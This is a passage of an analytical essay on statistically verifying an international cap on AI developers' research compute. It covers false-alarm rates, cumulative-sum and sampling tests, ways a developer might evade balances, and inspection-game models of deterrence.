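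An excess of 5,000 is 2.5 sigma, which the verifier would detect 80% of the time. To raise that to 95% without more false alarms, it would have to cut sigma to about 1.5%.

The problem is worse for a small budget because the error depends on the size of the site, not the size of the cap. An error of 2% of the site is 20% of a research budget that covers a tenth of the site. If the cap were 50% of the site, the same 6,600 accelerators would be only 13% of the budget.

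Even perfectly balanced accounts would not reveal hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that, without active concealment, inspectors could mostly find undeclared facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. With concealment, they couldn't rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000. If the accelerators are H100s, an excess of 6,600 at one declared site is smaller than any of these facilities, although fifty developers could each attempt the same excess.

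### Six hundred tests a year

Checking 50 sites monthly means 600 tests a year. If every site is honest and the false-alarm rate is 5%, about 30 of those tests will raise a false alarm. The IAEA glossary says inspectors generally choose a small false-alarm probability to limit the number of discrepancies they have to investigate.

To average one false alarm a year, the verifier needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 600, or about 0.17%. This raises the alarm threshold from 1.645 to 2.94 sigma, close to the three-sigma limit that the IAEA glossary gives as one of two traditional choices. The excess that the verifier detects 95% of the time rises from 3.3 to about 4.6 sigma, or 9,200 accelerators. A developer could then almost double its research compute before facing a 95% chance of detection.

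With an average of one false alarm a year, 63% of years will have at least one. If the parties want to cut that to 5% of years, the detectable excess rises to 5.4 sigma, or 10,800 accelerators, which is more than the research budget.

These calculations treat the 600 tests as independent. If each site's error were entirely systematic, the average would still be 30 false alarms a year at the 5% setting, but they would come from two or three sites that triggered an alarm every month. A second alarm at such a site would add almost no evidence. The verifier could investigate once and correct its estimate for that site. But if the developer had been cheating from the start and the investigation missed it, the correction would make the cheating look normal.

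### How many alarms are real

An official who receives an alarm wants to know the chance that the developer is cheating. Bayes' rule gives it as

share of alarms that are real = v × p / (v × p + (1 − v) × a)

where v is the share of tests in which a violation is under way, p is the detection probability and a is the false-alarm probability.

Suppose 1% of tests, or six a year, involve a real excess of 6,600 accelerators. At the 5% false-alarm setting, the verifier detects 5.7 of the six on average and raises 29.7 false alarms in the other 594 tests. Only 5.7 of 35.4 alarms, or 16%, are real, because tests with no excess outnumber tests with one by 99 to 1.

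The answer depends heavily on how common violations would be, which nobody knows. The table keeps the excess at 6,600 accelerators, which the verifier detects 95% of the time at the 5% setting and 64% of the time at the 0.17% setting.

| Tests with a real violation | Real alarms, 5% setting | Real alarms, 0.17% setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 28% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 79% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 98% |

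A successful treaty would make its own alarms less credible, because the fewer developers cheat, the larger the share of alarms that are false.

### A cheap second check

The verifier could avoid both 30 false alarms and a weak test by keeping the 5% threshold and putting each suspicious site through a second check, such as balancing the books by a different method. This adds little work because only about 35 of the 600 tests a year would need it. Suppose the second check confirms 90% of real violations and 10% of false alarms.

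| Rule | Violations found, out of six | False alarms a year | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold alone | 5.7 | 29.7 | 16% |
| 5% threshold, then second check | 5.1 | 3.0 | 63% |
| 0.5% threshold alone | 4.6 | 3.0 | 61% |
| 0.17% threshold alone | 3.8 | 1.0 | 79% |

With a single test, the verifier would need a 0.5% threshold to get as few false alarms, and it would then miss about a quarter of the violations.

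The benefit depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. Suppose a software update slows a developer's servers, and the verifier's outdated efficiency estimate leaves a gap in the balance. If the second check relies on the same estimate, it will confirm the false alarm. If the second check confirmed half of all false alarms, about 15 a year would remain and only 26% of the remaining alarms would be real.

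Error rates measured in testing may also not hold in practice. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) set three decision rules to a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary inference. It then tried five loads that weren't training, including inference requests that arrived in regular pulses, and all five scored as training. An asynchronous training run, in which chips don't all exchange updates at the same moment, scored as training only 59% and 47% of the time under two of the rules.

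A badly chosen reference can also cause missed detections. Kimpson tested a version of the current-based detector that modeled only text generation as normal work. When the data used to set the alarm threshold included idle periods, the threshold rose so high that the detector flagged no hidden training.

### A small excess all year

A developer could evade the monthly test by cheating a little every month. An excess of 2,000 accelerators is one sigma and a fifth of the research budget. At the 0.17% setting, the verifier would have less than a 3% chance of detecting it in any given month.

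One remedy is the cumulative-sum test used for plutonium plants. With an allowance of half a sigma a month and an alarm limit of about 4.6 sigma, fifty honest sites together will produce about one false alarm a year. Another is to add up each site's gaps for the whole year and test the total once. With a 2% false-alarm rate, fifty such tests a year also produce one false alarm on average.

The table compares the chance that each rule detects a steady excess within twelve months. The cumulative-sum figures are approximate and are calculated from a starting score of zero.

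| Steady excess (accelerators) | Monthly threshold | Cumulative sum | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 20% | 37% |
| 2,000 | 28% | 76% | 92% |
| 3,000 | 61% | 99% | 99.9% |

The yearly total is the most sensitive, but the verifier gets no result until December. With the cumulative sum, the verifier detects an excess of 2,000 after nine or ten months on average, and one of 3,000 after about five.

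*Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) gives a theoretical reason why the total does so well. It models an operator who wants to divert a fixed amount of material over several periods and an inspector who chooses a statistical test. If timing doesn't matter and the operator commits to a plan in advance, the inspector's best test uses only the sum of the gaps. When the errors are independent and equally large in every period, the operator's best plan is to take the same amount each time. The operator gains nothing by changing the schedule, because a test on the sum works equally well however the diversion is spread.

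The result doesn't hold when speed matters. Suppose a developer runs 6,000 extra accelerators for two months and then stops. The monthly threshold would have a 78% chance of detecting this, but the yearly total only 37%, because ten honest months dilute the excess. Avenhaus and Zamir found that when early diversion is worse for the inspector than late diversion, the inspector should be ready to raise an alarm partway through. A compute verifier would need a monthly test for short bursts as well as one of the slower tests, and would have to split its false-alarm allowance between them.

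Systematic errors would make both slower tests unreliable. If the 2% error at each site never changed, about eight of the fifty honest sites would always read high by at least 2,000 accelerators. Most of those eight would set off the cumulative-sum alarm within a year.

### Research recorded as customer service

The developer can avoid all of these tests by recording its extra research as customer service. Even if it does this with 6,600 accelerators, the balance has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm, the same as for an honest developer, however small sigma is.

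Rahman and Tajdari point out that even an agreement that restricts training but allows inference would need a way to tell the two apart on monitored hardware. Under a research cap, the verifier has to replay a sample of the recorded customer work and judge what each computation was for.

Suppose each record covers the same amount of compute, and examiners recognise mislabelled research half the time. The table shows how many customer-service records they must examine each month for a 95% chance of finding at least one false label.

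| Mislabelled research (accelerators) | Share of customer-service records | Records to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 6,600 | 9.4% | 63 |
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 420 |
| 100 | 0.14% | 4,200 |

A small sample can thus expose an excess that no balance would reveal. But the table's figures hold only if examiners never mistake genuine customer work for the developer's own research. They probably would, because some customers use AI models to do AI research. If 1% of honest records look suspicious, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten suspicious records even if every record is honest. To keep false alarms below 5%, the verifier would have to raise an alarm only when it finds at least 16. It would then have a 95% chance of detecting about 1,900 mislabelled accelerators. Sampling would be far less sensitive than in the table, but still more than three times as sensitive as the monthly balance.

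### Combining the two checks

The verifier needs both the balance and the sample, but it can't combine their detection probabilities, because the sample covers only work that appears in the records. If two checks each had a 95% chance of exposing the same violation and their errors were independent, a violator would escape both only once in 400 attempts. But a developer that leaves all its excess research out of the records faces only the balance, so adding the sample doesn't lower the limit of 6,600 accelerators.

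The second test also adds false alarms. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, an honest site has almost a 10% chance of an alarm each month, or about 58 false alarms a year across fifty sites. The verifier could bring the combined rate back to about 5% by setting each test's rate at 2.5%, but the smallest excess it can detect from the balance would then rise to about 7,200 accelerators.

A developer that splits its excess faces both checks. If it leaves 2,000 accelerators out of the records and mislabels another 1,000, the balance would raise an alarm 26% of the time and the sample 63% of the time, at a 5% false-alarm rate for each. If the two checks are independent, the combined chance of an alarm is 72%. If the balance raises an alarm only when the sample does, the combined chance is 63%.

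Some flaws would defeat both checks at once. If the developer had kept 6,600 chips off the inventory, the available total would omit them and there would be no records of their work to sample. Both checks would also fail if the developer had tampered with the computers that analyse the results. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification, such as chip security features, network taps and whistleblowers, but they put re-running declared work and balancing totals in a single layer, with shared equipment. A verifier that wants independent evidence should therefore pair the two checks with one from another layer, such as interviews with staff.

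### Inspection as a game

So far the developer's behaviour has been fixed in advance. In reality, the developer would look at the verifier's rules before deciding whether to cheat and how much. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) explains that this turns a statistical test into a game, because the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide what it has done.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes a simple version, ticket inspection. A passenger who doesn't buy a ticket saves the fare but risks a fine. If the fine is twenty times the fare, checking one passenger in twenty makes riding without a ticket cost the same on average as buying one. If inspectors checked everybody, they would collect no fines, because everyone would buy a ticket. Avenhaus found that Munich's figures came close to this rule, but the city's inspectors brought in only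 about half of what they cost, partly because regular fare dodgers recognised them.

Treaty verification also has to account for false alarms. If the verifier expected every developer to be honest, it would gain nothing from raising alarms, since all of them would be false. But if it stopped, developers could cheat safely. Avenhaus therefore finds no stable outcome in which the developer is always honest, as long as the verifier can choose in secret whether to check.

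The result changes if the verifier always checks and credibly announces its false-alarm rate first, an idea Avenhaus takes from his earlier book with M. J. Canty. The developer then has no reason to cheat when

p × C − (1 − p) × G ≥ a × F

where G is the gain from undetected cheating, C is the loss from being caught and F is the cost to an honest developer of a false alarm. Unlike in Cankaya's condition, a developer that is caught loses the gain as well as paying the penalty. Raising the false-alarm rate lowers the alarm threshold and so increases p. The verifier's best choice is the lowest rate that satisfies the condition, because anything higher only creates more false alarms.

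That rate depends on what the developer would otherwise do. Suppose a developer gains in proportion to its excess, and the penalty is three times the gain from 6,600 accelerators. The table gives the rate the verifier would have to announce to deter each size of excess. It leaves out the term a × F, which would be small at these rates if a false alarm does much less harm than a conviction.

| Excess (accelerators) | Detection probability needed | False-alarm rate needed |
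|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 2,000 | 9.2% | 1.0% |
| 4,000 | 17% | 0.15% |
| 6,600 | 25% | 0.004% |

Deterring the smallest excess in the table requires the highest false-alarm rate. A small excess brings a small gain, but it also barely moves the balance, so the verifier needs a more sensitive alarm. Deterring cheating of every size would take a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%, or nine false alarms a year across the fifty sites.

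If the parties care only about an excess of 5,000 or more, a rate of 0.04% is enough, or about one false alarm every four years. However, the verifier would detect an excess of 5,000 in only a fifth of months. This is acceptable if the penalty deters cheating, but a poor outcome if a developer cheats anyway.

In a two-period model, Avenhaus and Zamir raised the operator's penalty for an alarm from 0.4 to 6 times the gain from an undetected diversion. The inspector's best false-alarm rate fell from 50% to 1.7%, and the operator's probability of diverting fell from 87% to 41%. But the chance that a diversion would go undetected rose from 14% to 84%. The model assumes that the penalty is the same whether or not the operator has diverted anything, so these extreme figures aren't a forecast for a real treaty.

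The payoffs, G and C, are the weak point of any such calculation, because a verifier can measure sigma but can only guess at them. The foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's *Inspection Games over Time* (2020) explains that when inspectors only want to detect a violation quickly, their best strategy depends on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. When they want to deter violations, it also depends on political quantities, such as how much a government wants to cheat.

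The timing of checks also affects deterrence. Avenhaus considers a year that ends with a thorough inspection and allows one extra visit before then. If the violator can see the visit and there are no errors, the inspector's best date is the middle of the year, and the violator can expect half a year before detection. If the violator can't see the visit, the inspector should choose a random date in the first 63% of the year. The violator's expected time before detection then falls to 37% of a year, a little over four months, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter a violation. For compute, this favours reading meters remotely at times the developer can't observe.

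### Choosing the interval

Checking less often can make the original target of 5,000 accelerators achievable. Quarterly balances make 200 tests a year, so a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per test gives one false alarm a year on average. If monthly errors are independent, sigma for a quarter is about 1.15%, and the verifier would detect an excess of 4,900 accelerators with 95% probability. The four numbers would then be 5,000 accelerators, 95%, one quarter and one false alarm a year. An excess that began mid-quarter might not be fully visible until the end of the next quarter, so detection could take up to six months. If the errors were systematic, the detectable excess would be 8,400 accelerators, and the verifier would again miss the target.

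Less frequent checks detect a lower rate of cheating, but allow more unauthorised work before each check. At the 5% setting with a 2% sigma, a monthly check detects 6,600 extra accelerators, which have done 6,600 accelerator-months of work by then. A yearly check detects 1,900, but they have done about 22,800 accelerator-months by then. If they are H100s at 30% utilisation, that is about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk.

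The table gives the excess, in accelerators, that the verifier would detect 95% of the time at one site, assuming errors are independent from month to month. If the errors are entirely systematic, the monthly figures apply to every interval.

| Monthly sigma | Checking interval | 5% false alarms per check | 1% false alarms per check | 0.17% false alarms per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Month | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
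| 1% | Quarter | 1,900 | 2,300 | 2,600 |
| 1% | Year | 950 | 1,100 | 1,300 |
| 2% | Month | 6,600 | 7,900 | 9,200 |
| 2% | Quarter | 3,800 | 4,600 | 5,300 |
| 2% | Year | 1,900 | 2,300 | 2,600 |
| 4% | Month | 13,200 | 15,900 | 18,300 |
| 4% | Quarter | 7,600 | 9,200 | 10,600 |
| 4% | Year | 3,800 | 4,600 | 5,300 |
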